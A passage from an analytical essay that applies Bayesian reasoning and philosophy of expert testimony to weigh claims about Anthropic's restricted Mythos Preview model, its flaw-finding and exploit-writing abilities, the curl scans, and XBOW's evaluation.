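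The ratio can therefore be high for one of a company's statements and low for the next. However, the public could use both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, and a company may be more careful when it expects people to check its claims.

Many sceptics compared Mythos Preview to GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The sceptics argued that if the alarm about GPT-2 was exaggerated, the alarm about Mythos Preview probably was too.

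One case can't support much of a conclusion. Under Laplace's rule, when all *n* outcomes so far have been the same, the probability that the next one will match them is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no cases, that gives 50%. With one false alarm, the probability that the next alarm is false rises to 67%. The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, and these two involve different kinds of claim. OpenAI was wrong, or at least early, about what people would do with GPT-2, but not about what GPT-2 could write. The episode is a reason to doubt a company's forecasts of harm, but it has little bearing on whether a model wrote 181 exploits.

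### Two policies from April 2026

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and technology writer Cal Newport proposed that readers "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone independent has checked it. That amounts to giving every company claim a likelihood ratio close to 1. Newport argued that the supposedly alarming skill was years old, citing a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities it was given. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain he called solid incremental progress. He suspected that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks.

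A reader who discounts all testimony equally loses the good evidence with the bad. Chan's review suggests that an announcement's specific figures deserve far more trust than its adjectives. Newport himself relied on Anthropic's figures for both models when he argued that the improvement was small.

Newport can fairly answer that he was accepting the figures for the sake of argument, to show that they didn't justify the alarm even if true. But he chose the less striking figures. He mentioned the Firefox attack only to pass on a researcher's objections that it needed certain security features switched off and built on results from Opus. He left out the count of working exploits, which had risen from 2 to 181. Even on his chosen benchmark, the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. And if the skill was years old, the claim that Mythos Preview had it was unsurprising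 and needed only modest evidence.

His independent evidence was also weaker than it looked. He cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and then AISLE's experiment as a further finding, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the executive had been quoting AISLE. AISLE had also shown its models where to look, as the last section described.

The better defence of Newport's policy is that waiting often does little harm. By May, AISI had published its own tests of two versions of Mythos Preview. A hospital with at least six months to prepare could wait a few weeks for those results, but a maintainer with an unpatched flaw had to act sooner.

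The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Claude Mythos #2*, he argued that Anthropic was probably telling the truth because lying would have been foolish.

1. If the main claims were false, everyone would know within months.
2. Anthropic's reputation would then suffer permanently, and nobody would listen to its next safety warning.
3. It would have gained almost nothing lasting in return, so it had no incentive to lie, "certainly not outside of the margins".

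He also quoted another commenter's point that Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, had joined Project Glasswing and had no reason to lie on its behalf. (How much such actions prove is a matter for the section on what speakers stand to gain or lose.)

Fear of exposure is a good reason to think a company won't fabricate its claims outright, but a company can also mislead people badly with accurate numbers. The numbers were accurate in the comparison between Claude 3 Opus and the old GPT-4, and in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o. Fear of exposure does little to prevent this, because there is no lie to expose. Exposure is also slower when few people can use the model. When Anthropic announced the flaws it said it had found, developers had patched fewer than 1% of them, so outsiders couldn't yet examine the rest.

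Mowshowitz could reply that he had allowed for minor exaggeration, and that Anthropic had made anything worse unusually easy to expose by promising to publish the details of each flaw 135 days after first reporting it privately. He also challenged sceptics to use public models to find new flaws as serious as those Mythos Preview had found, on a similar budget and timescale, instead of rediscovering flaws whose location they already knew.

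Later evidence favours Mowshowitz on exploits. The April version of Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures exploit development, and that doesn't fit Newport's picture of a lightly tuned Opus 4.6. Newport was closer to the truth about finding flaws than his critics allowed, since Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at it. But Mowshowitz's success in this case doesn't prove that his reasoning works in general. Anyone who had applied it to OpenAI's announcement of o3 would have believed the FrontierMath score, rightly as far as anyone knows, but would also have expected far too much of the released model.

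A reader in April could have done better than either policy by judging the claims separately. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could routinely write exploits where Opus 4.6 almost always failed. It gave counts, which partners with access could have contradicted. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of making this claim if it were true and a 3% chance if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 30, and a prior of 5% rises to 61%. Anthropic also claimed, more vaguely, that the model was far better than any public model at *finding* flaws. An enthusiastic company might say this on weak evidence, so the chance of hearing it if it were false is higher, perhaps 30%. With the same 90% chance if it were true, the ratio is 3, and even a more generous prior of 20% rises only to 43%.

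These percentages are guesses, and the 3% is the most doubtful because it has to cover honest mistakes as well as lies. Price named two causes of false testimony, the intention to deceive and the danger of being deceived, and Mowshowitz's argument deals only with the first. Engineers who mistakenly believe that their model has written a working exploit aren't afraid of exposure.

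## Who is competent to judge

Good engineers make fewer honest mistakes than poor ones, but an outsider who can't read an exploit can't easily tell which engineers are good. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers said Mythos Preview was far ahead of public models, while AISLE's chief scientist said Anthropic had overstated how exclusive the model's abilities were. Both sides were plainly specialists. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether people who remain novices can have good reasons to trust one of two rival experts more than the other.

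Trusting speakers by default doesn't help when they contradict each other, because it would entitle a hearer to believe either one, and they can't both be right. A novice also can't follow most of the argument, because experts reason largely from statements the novice has no way to check. Goldman calls these esoteric (statements anyone can check are exoteric). He therefore looks for evidence about the experts themselves, and lists five kinds: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

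### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Novices can learn something from a debate they don't understand. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, she probably knows more about the subject, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show good coaching. By this measure AISLE did fairly well. It answered the complaint about hints with its whole-file scanner, and it published the embarrassing results of the test on repaired code. The measure is less fair to the developer of a restricted model. Anthropic couldn't discuss most of the flaws it had found without putting users of unpatched software at risk, so its silence about them didn't indicate incompetence.

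Agreement from additional experts also counts, unless they would repeat their leader's opinion whether or not it was true. Few additional experts can offer useful testimony about a restricted model. Only about fifty organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April, so most security experts who commented on it had read about it but never used it.

Goldman treats credentials as a summary of other experts' opinions, since universities and employers vouch for the people who meet their standards. Degrees are a poor guide in software security. Daniel Stenberg, who has led development of the data-transfer software curl for almost thirty years, never went to university. A place in Project Glasswing is also a weaker credential than it looks, because Anthropic chose partners that build or maintain important software, and that work doesn't make them good at measuring what an AI model can do.

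Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests matter. In it, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing about an interest helps a novice choose between two sides only when just one of them has it. Here both do, since Anthropic sells the model and AISLE sells a rival way of finding flaws.

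Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Many claims that only specialists can check when they are made can later be checked by anyone. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see. Some predictions about software can be checked in the same way. In April 2026, Stenberg estimated that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities that year, which would be a record. By November the project had confirmed 81, so he was right to expect a sharp rise and, if anything, underestimated it.

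That is a good reason to trust him about flaws in curl, but it doesn't show how well he judges AI models. Hardly anybody has a record of judging restricted models, because claims about them take so long to check. The hashes Anthropic published in April should help build such records as the company releases the details behind them.

### Tests that a novice can apply

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about what novices can do. In "Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony" (2011), she argues that an ordinary person with web access can work out whom to believe about climate change. The novice should first consider the speakers' expertise, honesty and what she calls their epistemic responsibility. Responsible experts let their peers examine their work, and they answer objections instead of repeating a claim that others have refuted. The novice should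 then check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Most of this works for restricted models. A reader who can't follow a dispute about memory errors can still see whether someone publishes their data and admits their mistakes. Consensus works less well. Thousands of climate scientists can study the same temperature records, but a consensus about Mythos Preview in April would mostly have been about Anthropic's own documents.

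In "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2020), C. Thi Nguyen examines fields where no simple test reveals expertise. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car starts. But Nguyen thinks that in ethics and art, only people with good judgement can recognise it in others. He calls such fields cognitive islands. People with poor judgement in these fields will choose poor advisers, learn from them, and then choose even worse ones.

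Much of software security has clear tests. Even a novice can see whether an exploit takes over a computer. It is harder to judge whether a program's odd behavior counts as a vulnerability, and even specialists disagree. A broad claim that one model is far better than another is harder still to judge, since the answer depends on the tasks. When a model is restricted, the developer and its partners can run tests that outsiders can't, so an outsider may be no better able to judge a claim than if no tests existed.

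A real expert can also mislead novices by judging questions outside their field. Nathan Ballantyne calls this "Epistemic Trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that name. Linus Pauling, for example, was a great chemist who promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne notes that some trespassers lack the other field's evidence, some its skills, and some both, and that many questions belong to several fields at once. Whether Mythos Preview endangered hospitals depended on what the model could do, how attackers work and how quickly hospitals install patches, and few people know much about all three.

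### The curl scan

Most of these difficulties came up in May 2026, when a Mythos scan of curl produced the sceptics' favourite piece of evidence. curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he never used the model himself. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and he signed the contract, but weeks later he still had no access. He then accepted an offer to have someone with access, whom he chose not to name, run the scan and send him the results. He received the report on 6 May and published his verdict on 11 May.

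The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The word amused Stenberg, because only the AI had confirmed them. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed with one of the five and gave it the lowest of the project's four severity levels. Three others were false positives that described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the team decided the last was "just a bug". The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

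Stenberg compared this with what other AI tools had done for curl, mainly those of AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better at finding problems, and he concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". But he added that curl was only one codebase and the model might be much better on others. He thought all modern AI models were good at finding flaws, and he urged every software project to use them.

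Stenberg is a much better authority on some of these claims than on others. Nobody can judge better than he and his team whether a finding is a real vulnerability in curl. He is also well placed to compare Mythos with the earlier tools, but the comparison is uneven because, as he acknowledged, those tools ran first and had many more easy bugs to find. He has no special knowledge of Anthropic's motives, so a reader has no more reason to believe him about the marketing stunt than to believe any other intelligent observer.

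### Skill and access

Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses to a crime. A juror who didn't see the crime can still ask whether each witness had the "opportunity and ability" to see it. He also imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem trustworthy until he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Someone describing a restricted model can have the ability without the opportunity, or the reverse. Here the ability is skill in the domain, such as telling a real vulnerability from a false alarm, and the opportunity is experience with the model.

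Engineers at the security company XBOW had both when they compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Even such engineers can go wrong if they assume that other people's tasks resemble theirs.

Someone with access but little skill can report what the model cost, how long it took and how many flaws it listed, but can't tell how many are real. Such a person reading the Mythos report on curl would have announced five confirmed vulnerabilities instead of one.

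Skilled critics without access can check published flaws, spot weak inferences, and attempt the same task with public models. A success, like AISLE's with the FreeBSD flaw, disproves any claim that only the restricted model could do the task. But these critics can't show that the restricted model is unable to do something, because a public model's failure doesn't show whether a stronger one would also fail.

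Stenberg was in a slightly better position, because he had the results of one scan. Someone else had run it, but he didn't think that mattered much, since he wouldn't have had time to explore many different prompts anyway. He was right as far as fixing curl was concerned, but it matters a good deal for judging the model. In his weekly email of 3 July, he announced that the full report, with 35 findings, was public, but said he couldn't share the prompts or describe how the scan had worked. He therefore couldn't say whether the scan's budget was comparable to that of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which took about a thousand runs.

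Most commentators have neither skill nor access, so their articles are only as good as their sources. Newport, for example, isn't a security specialist, and he relied heavily on AISLE's experiment. Readers can judge the strength of his case by looking at that experiment, and they can ignore his professorship.

### Was there anything left to find?

Many people told Stenberg that a low count was to be expected because curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world. The Mythos report contained a similar remark about curl's most heavily used code. Stenberg said this might be true, but curl certainly still had security problems.

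Curl's release of 29 April fixed eight vulnerabilities, by Stenberg's count, and the next, on 24 June, fixed 18, a record for the project. Stenberg rated four of the 18 medium and the rest low. The fix for the flaw found by the Mythos scan was due in the June release, so that flaw is probably one of the 18. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that another had been in the code since March 2001. It could make a program reuse an old connection after the user had switched to a different security certificate. According to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, Joshua Rogers of AISLE found it, and it was still present in the April release. The Mythos scan took place about a week after that release, and it almost certainly covered the affected code and missed the flaw.

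Stenberg counted nine more security fixes in September's release, and October's had 22. That brings the total since the scan to 48, not counting the flaw that Mythos found. Some of these flaws may have entered the code after May. But half of curl's vulnerabilities are more than six years old when someone finds them, so most of the 48 were probably already in the code when Mythos scanned it.

If curl had had almost no flaws left, later searches would have found almost nothing, so that explanation is wrong. It is more plausible that the remaining flaws were hard to find. In that case, any single search would turn up very few, while many people searching for months would turn up dozens. AISLE itself explained the Mythos result in this way, according to SecurityWeek, although it had found six of the June flaws and could have used the occasion to belittle a competitor. (The explanation also flatters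 AISLE.)

In early June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl as part of a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 12 June that the search had produced 22 issues, one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. Mythos had also found one confirmed vulnerability.

We would expect this if curl's remaining flaws were hard to find, but also if Stenberg was right that Mythos was no better than other tools. Results on other programs could help distinguish the two explanations. Mythos should do no better than its rivals on any program if Stenberg was right, whereas if curl is a hard case, it should do better on programs with more flaws left to find, as Firefox's developers reported it did.

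The May scan may also not have been very thorough. If so, a more determined search with an Anthropic model should have found more, and by the autumn one had. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. Stenberg says Tong found it with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a new service that checks important open-source software. It isn't clear whether this flaw was in the code in May. But curl's vulnerability database also credits "Luna with Claude" with finding a minor flaw that had been there since 2022, so the May scan missed something that an Anthropic model later helped find.

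That doesn't prove the May scan was careless. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said which model OSS Scanner uses, and it may well be newer than the one he judged in May.

In November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs at all. The last report was wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have accepted some of the 36 in May.

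| Search of curl | What it reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May | 5 vulnerabilities and about 20 other bugs | 1, low severity |
| Trail of Bits engineer, one week, June | 22 issues | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities and 23 other bugs | 5, low severity |

### How much one codebase can show

The May curl result bears on Anthropic's vaguer claim, that Mythos Preview was far better than public models at finding flaws, but barely on the claim about writing exploits. The reader in the last section gave the vaguer claim a probability of 43% after hearing Anthropic's announcement. How far should the curl result have lowered that probability?

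Suppose that a scan of curl with an ordinary AI tool turns up one confirmed vulnerability on average, and that a far better model would turn up three. If a scan finds *m* flaws on average, and each flaw turns up independently of the others, the chance of finding exactly one is about

*m* × e^(−*m*),

where e is roughly 2.718. This gives 37% for the ordinary tool and 15% for the far better model. The likelihood ratio is 15 divided by 37, or about 0.4, and the reader's 43% falls to 23%.

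The people who replied that curl was a hard case were in effect disputing the figure of three. If curl's remaining flaws are so well hidden that even a far better model would find only 1.5 on average, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the reader ends up at 41%, almost where they started. Doubts about the scan also raise the ratio. If there is an even chance that the scan was too brief for a better model to show its advantage, the ratio is 0.7 and the reader ends up at 35%.

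So a sceptic could reasonably take the curl result as modest evidence against the claim, and a defender could reasonably say that it changed little, but neither could treat it as decisive. Scanning more programs would have helped more than arguing further about curl. If five unrelated projects had each been scanned like this, with the same averages of one and three, and each had confirmed exactly one vulnerability, the combined ratio would have been about 0.01, and the reader's 43% would have fallen below 1%.

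## What the speaker stands to gain or lose

Few outsiders could arrange five more scans themselves, so they depend on people with access, nearly all of whom stand to gain or lose by what they say. That interest weakens a report but doesn't refute it. How much it weakens the report depends on how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose a company always calls its new model a major advance when it is one, and does so 80% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, so a reader who gave the claim a 20% probability moves only to 24%. Now suppose a rival agrees that the model is a major advance 60% of the time when it is one, and 10% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is then 6, and the same reader moves from 20% to 60%. The rival often fails to acknowledge a real advance, but its agreement is much better evidence because it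 rarely agrees when the claim is false.

The seller's ratio is still above 1, so the announcement is some evidence for the claim. It would count against the claim only if the company were more likely to boast about ordinary models than about exceptional ones.

When the two companies say that the model is nothing special, the seller's word is stronger evidence than the rival's. If the rival says this whenever it doesn't agree that the model is a real advance, its ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or 0.44, and the reader's estimate of the chance that the advance is real falls from 20% to 10%. The seller would never say it about a real advance, so if the seller said it, the reader could conclude that the model isn't one.

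### Words that cost nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that when a well-informed speaker faces no direct penalty for lying and the listener knows that their interests differ, the speaker can convey only the rough category the truth falls into. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

Suppose a model's quality lies somewhere between 0 and 100, readers think every value equally likely, and the company wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If readers believed its exact figures, it would add 10. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the company would then add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Readers can still learn something from two vague messages, "ordinary" for models below 30 and "impressive" for models above it. Readers who hear "ordinary" guess 15, and those who hear "impressive" guess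 65. A company whose model rates 25 would like them to believe 35. Since 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is, it honestly says "ordinary". If the company wanted to add 25 points or more, readers could learn nothing even from these two messages.

The company in this example is honest only because "impressive" would make readers think more highly of its model than it wants them to. A developer that wanted readers to think as highly of its model as possible would say "impressive" every time.

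Speakers usually lose something by making false statements. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from statements that carry no penalty for lying to statements the listener can verify, where the speaker can leave things out but can't lie. Anthropic's adjectives in April were close to the no-penalty end. The hashes it published were closer to the verifiable end, because the details it releases later have to match them.

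Legal liability also discourages lying, but it can make warnings less informative. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Investors can sue a company for omitting a serious risk, but can hardly sue it for listing an unnecessary one. Careful lawyers would therefore include this warning even if they thought the danger remote, so it is weak evidence of the danger, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

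### When a biased speaker says something unwelcome

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do well to listen to a biased adviser. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies his argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. For example, if a general who favours almost every war advises against a particular one, the plan for it is probably badly flawed.

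*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) uses a simple model of such a source, which reports the truth when it knows it and otherwise gives the answer it would like to be true. A seller who knew the truth one time in five would behave exactly like the company at the start of this section, praising every real advance and 80% of ordinary AI models. The seller would call a model ordinary only when it knew that was true.

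Readers who already believe a claim usually learn more from a source biased towards it than from an equally well-informed source biased against it. If the first source rejected the claim, that would be conclusive, whereas the second might reject it even if it were true. People in the experiment tended to choose the source biased towards the claim when both were equally reliable.

A strong enough bias can make advice useless. In the model in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), a policymaker rightly ignores objections from an adviser who is very hostile to a project, because that adviser would also object to many projects worth doing. Speakers can also fake candour. A seller might confess to a small fault so that customers will believe her about everything else. She loses very little by this, so it helps to ask how much a speaker lost by making an admission.

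### What each side wants

Developers have obvious reasons to exaggerate. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, and discussed how withholding Mythos Preview might affect a rumoured share sale. Anthropic planned to charge Project Glasswing's participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. It also cited the model's abilities as another reason for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that suits Anthropic as an American developer.

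But a frightening claim can also lead a government to shut down the developer's product. After the June shutdown, Fortune (2026) wrote that investors had to consider whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for a government willing to switch off its flagship model overnight. Anthropic's own prospectus warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to impress Wall Street while reassuring governments. That September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. That statement deserved somewhat more weight than it would have in April, because officials had since shown that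 they would act on such fears.

Glasswing's partners received early access and free credits, and many of them sell security products. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Cisco's security chief saying that AI had "crossed a threshold" and that there was "no going back". Cisco sells such products, so it benefits when customers are alarmed.

Some partner statements were less convenient for the companies making them. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, said it had found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. The bugs were apparently in its own products, so it was also admitting how much it had missed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports this figure and a false alarm rate of about 30%. It also reports that security vendors consistently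 found the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. Vendors sell that expertise, or tools that embody it, so they would probably have said this anyway. Stenberg's experience with curl is better evidence that the models need experts, because he had no AI security product to sell and his team still had to reject four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

AISLE gains when people conclude that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its report that cheap models raised false alarms on repaired code is therefore more persuasive than its report of their successes. (It wasn't an entirely free confession, as a reader had already found the problem.)

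Commentators have reputations to protect. On 13 April the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" but granted that the new models write effective exploits without human help. This concession supported what he had told his readers a few weeks earlier, in an essay about a coming age in which AIs are superhumanly good at finding and exploiting flaws, even though it seems to hurt his argument about the announcement.

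Platformer's columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic and gave this as one reason for seeking outside opinions. The disclosure lets readers allow for a bias, though it doesn't remove one. The first outsider he quoted, Alex Stamos, who called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary," was himself an executive at a security company.

### The price of early access

Companies that test unreleased models want the developer to invite them again, which can affect what they write even if nobody threatens them. Suppose a tester who didn't care about future access would announce a major advance 90% of the time if there was one and 10% of the time if there wasn't. The announcement would then be 9 times as likely if the advance was real. If worry about future access raises the 10% to 40%, it is only 2.25 times as likely. The 90% hardly changes, because testers don't need encouragement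 to praise a model that deserves it.

Contracts can also restrict what testers say. In May an Anthropic spokesperson said that Glasswing had never had its own non-disclosure agreement, but that the partners' contracts included confidentiality protections. According to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), partners had asked for these protections, partly because they feared attackers would target them. In the week of 11 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally share their findings, even with the press. XBOW published its evaluation of Mythos Preview on 12 May.

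### XBOW's evaluation

XBOW sells an AI system that attacks its customers' websites, with their permission, to find weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation* gives an idea of the money at stake. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, describes the results of its evaluation of Anthropic's model in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026). Anthropic had invited XBOW to test the model about two months before the evaluation came out, and XBOW assigned ten experts to it.

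XBOW's main test used versions of open-source web applications with known flaws. The model attacked each application through XBOW's system and could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script. It passed only if the system confirmed a working exploit for the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code.

A 42% cut in missed flaws means little without the starting figure. In an earlier post on GPT-5.5, Ziegler (2026) wrote that Opus 4.6 missed 18% of the flaws in XBOW's benchmark. If the conditions were the same, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, which means it found about 90% of the flaws, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6.

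Other results were less favorable to Mythos Preview. XBOW asked models to judge whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, using borderline examples. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, though XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku. Ziegler found that Mythos Preview tended to apply rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent.

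Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much as an Opus model. After accounting for running costs, XBOW considered the model "not best-in-class", so it often preferred GPT-5.5.

SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* calls XBOW's testing of Mythos Preview "independent benchmarking". XBOW used its own tests, but it had strong commercial reasons to prefer some results to others. On 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, XBOW's Waisman and de Moor (2026) criticised Anthropic for running a "private club", praised OpenAI's wider release and announced a partnership with OpenAI. On 3 June, XBOW added GPT-5.5 to its product. Ford (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, called it the most efficient model XBOW had tested for finding vulnerabilities and said it missed 44% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. That is almost the same improvement as Mythos Preview's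 42%.

| XBOW's finding | Why XBOW might welcome it | Why XBOW might not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a major advance | Better models improve its product; praise may win further access | It had sided publicly with OpenAI and couldn't yet offer customers Mythos Preview |
| The model needs the right tools around it | It sells such tools | No obvious reason |
| The model judges safety worse than Opus 4.6 | It sells safety checks | Anthropic might be annoyed |
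| Other models can give better value | It was about to sell tests run on GPT-5.5 | Anthropic might be annoyed |
| The model found weaknesses in XBOW's own code | It shows that the test was serious | It is embarrassing for a security company |

The critical findings were unwelcome mainly to Anthropic. XBOW could use most of them to sell its product, and soon did, which weakens the case for giving them extra weight because they look brave. On 2 June, Ciccone (2026) told customers in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* that a model alone wasn't enough, and described the "guardian" model XBOW uses to check whether each step of an attack is safe.

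Ziegler himself pointed out how well one result suited his employer, XBOW. Taking away access to the live website hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. He wrote that XBOW offers a way for models to work safely on live sites. His post ends by inviting readers to ask for a demonstration.

None of this makes the critical findings false. XBOW's interest probably affected which comparisons it emphasised more than it affected the numbers, and Ziegler cites an outside analysis of AISI's results that reached a similar conclusion about cost. But a reader who had only XBOW's word that Mythos Preview needs the right tools should barely change their view. If XBOW would say this 95% of the time when it was true and 75% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, much like that of a company praising its own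 model.

XBOW's praise is better evidence, because XBOW had reasons to withhold it. It had just sided with Anthropic's competitor, and a model that could find flaws without much help might one day make XBOW's product less necessary. Yet XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance, and one tester said it came closer than anything before it to being able to "just go and find something". XBOW also reported that the model had found real flaws in the V8 sandbox, a protective barrier in the Chrome browser, where previous approaches, presumably including XBOW's own, had produced many findings but no real flaws.

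Suppose XBOW would write such a favourable report 80% of the time if Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws than the public models of early April. If it wasn't, XBOW might still write the same report 20% of the time to keep its early access. The report is then four times as likely if the model was far better, so a reader who thought this 35% likely after the curl scan would move to 68%.

Epoch AI sells no security tools, and its June index supports the praise, at least for exploits. The index puts Mythos Preview further ahead of GPT-5.5 than XBOW's figures do. XBOW's partnership with OpenAI would have pushed its judgement towards a smaller lead, but the choice of tests could also explain the difference. XBOW's main test covered only attacks on web applications, while Epoch AI's index drew on a wider range of tests.

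### Does withholding a model prove anything?

Anthropic also acted on its claim by refusing to sell the model to the public. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is convincing because anyone making a false claim would lose too much by taking it. A ten-year guarantee on a fridge is one example, since it would ruin a company whose fridges break after three years.

Withholding a model is, by itself, poor evidence that the model is exceptional, because a developer with an ordinary model can have more to gain from withholding it. Suppose the publicity from withholding is worth $500 million to any developer, and general release would earn $2 billion for an exceptional model but only $200 million for an ordinary one. By withholding, the developer of the exceptional model would lose $1.5 billion, while the developer of the ordinary model would gain $300 million.

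These sums are invented, but Anthropic did get publicity from withholding its model. Schneier thought the PR play had worked, and by his account OpenAI soon announced that it had an equally frightening model and wouldn't release it to the public either. Withholding a model doesn't separate strong models from weak ones if a competitor can do the same within a week. The free credits weren't much of a sacrifice either, since even at full price, $100 million was little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic.

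Anthropic let competitors such as Google and Microsoft use Mythos Preview, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. This would have been risky with an ordinary model, because the competitors' engineers would soon have noticed if it was no better than Opus 4.6. If a developer would take this risk 50% of the time with an exceptional model and 10% of the time with an ordinary one, then seeing it take the risk should multiply the odds that the model is exceptional by 5.

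The partners' decision to join is much weaker evidence, although one of the commenters Mowshowitz quoted relied on it. Joining required little of them, and free access to a good model is worth having even if the developer has exaggerated. If 95% of invited companies would join when the claims were true and 80% when they weren't, a company would be only about 1.2 times as likely to join if the claims were true. Partners' reports after using the model are more informative than their decision to join.

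Anthropic's choice to keep the model restricted also became harder to interpret over time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from late April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access. From then on, the restriction reflected the government's fears as well as Anthropic's judgement of its model.

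## Which reports reach the public, and what silence shows

A partner that used a restricted model to find dozens of flaws may appear on the developer's website, while one that found nothing may never report that publicly. Selection is any process that makes some results more likely than others to reach the public. It can change what a set of reports proves even when every report is accurate.

Suppose a developer gives a model to 50 partners, whose results are independent. If the model is ordinary, each partner has a 20% chance of a striking success. If it is a leap, each has a 60% chance. A journalist picks six partners at random, and all six report a striking success. Each success is three times as likely if the model is a leap, so the likelihood ratio for all six is 3⁶, or 729. A reader who thought a leap only 5% likely should now think it 97% likely.

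Now suppose the company picks the six. If the model is ordinary, ten of the 50 partners would succeed on average, and there is about a 95% chance that at least six would. If the model is a leap, at least six successes are practically certain. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05, so the reader's probability of a leap stays at about 5%.

| How the six successes came to light | Likelihood ratio for a leap |
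|---|---|
| A journalist picked six partners at random, and all six had succeeded | 729 |
| The company picked six successes from all 50 partners and didn't mention the rest | About 1.05 |
| All 50 partners reported, and only six had succeeded | About 1 in 24 billion |

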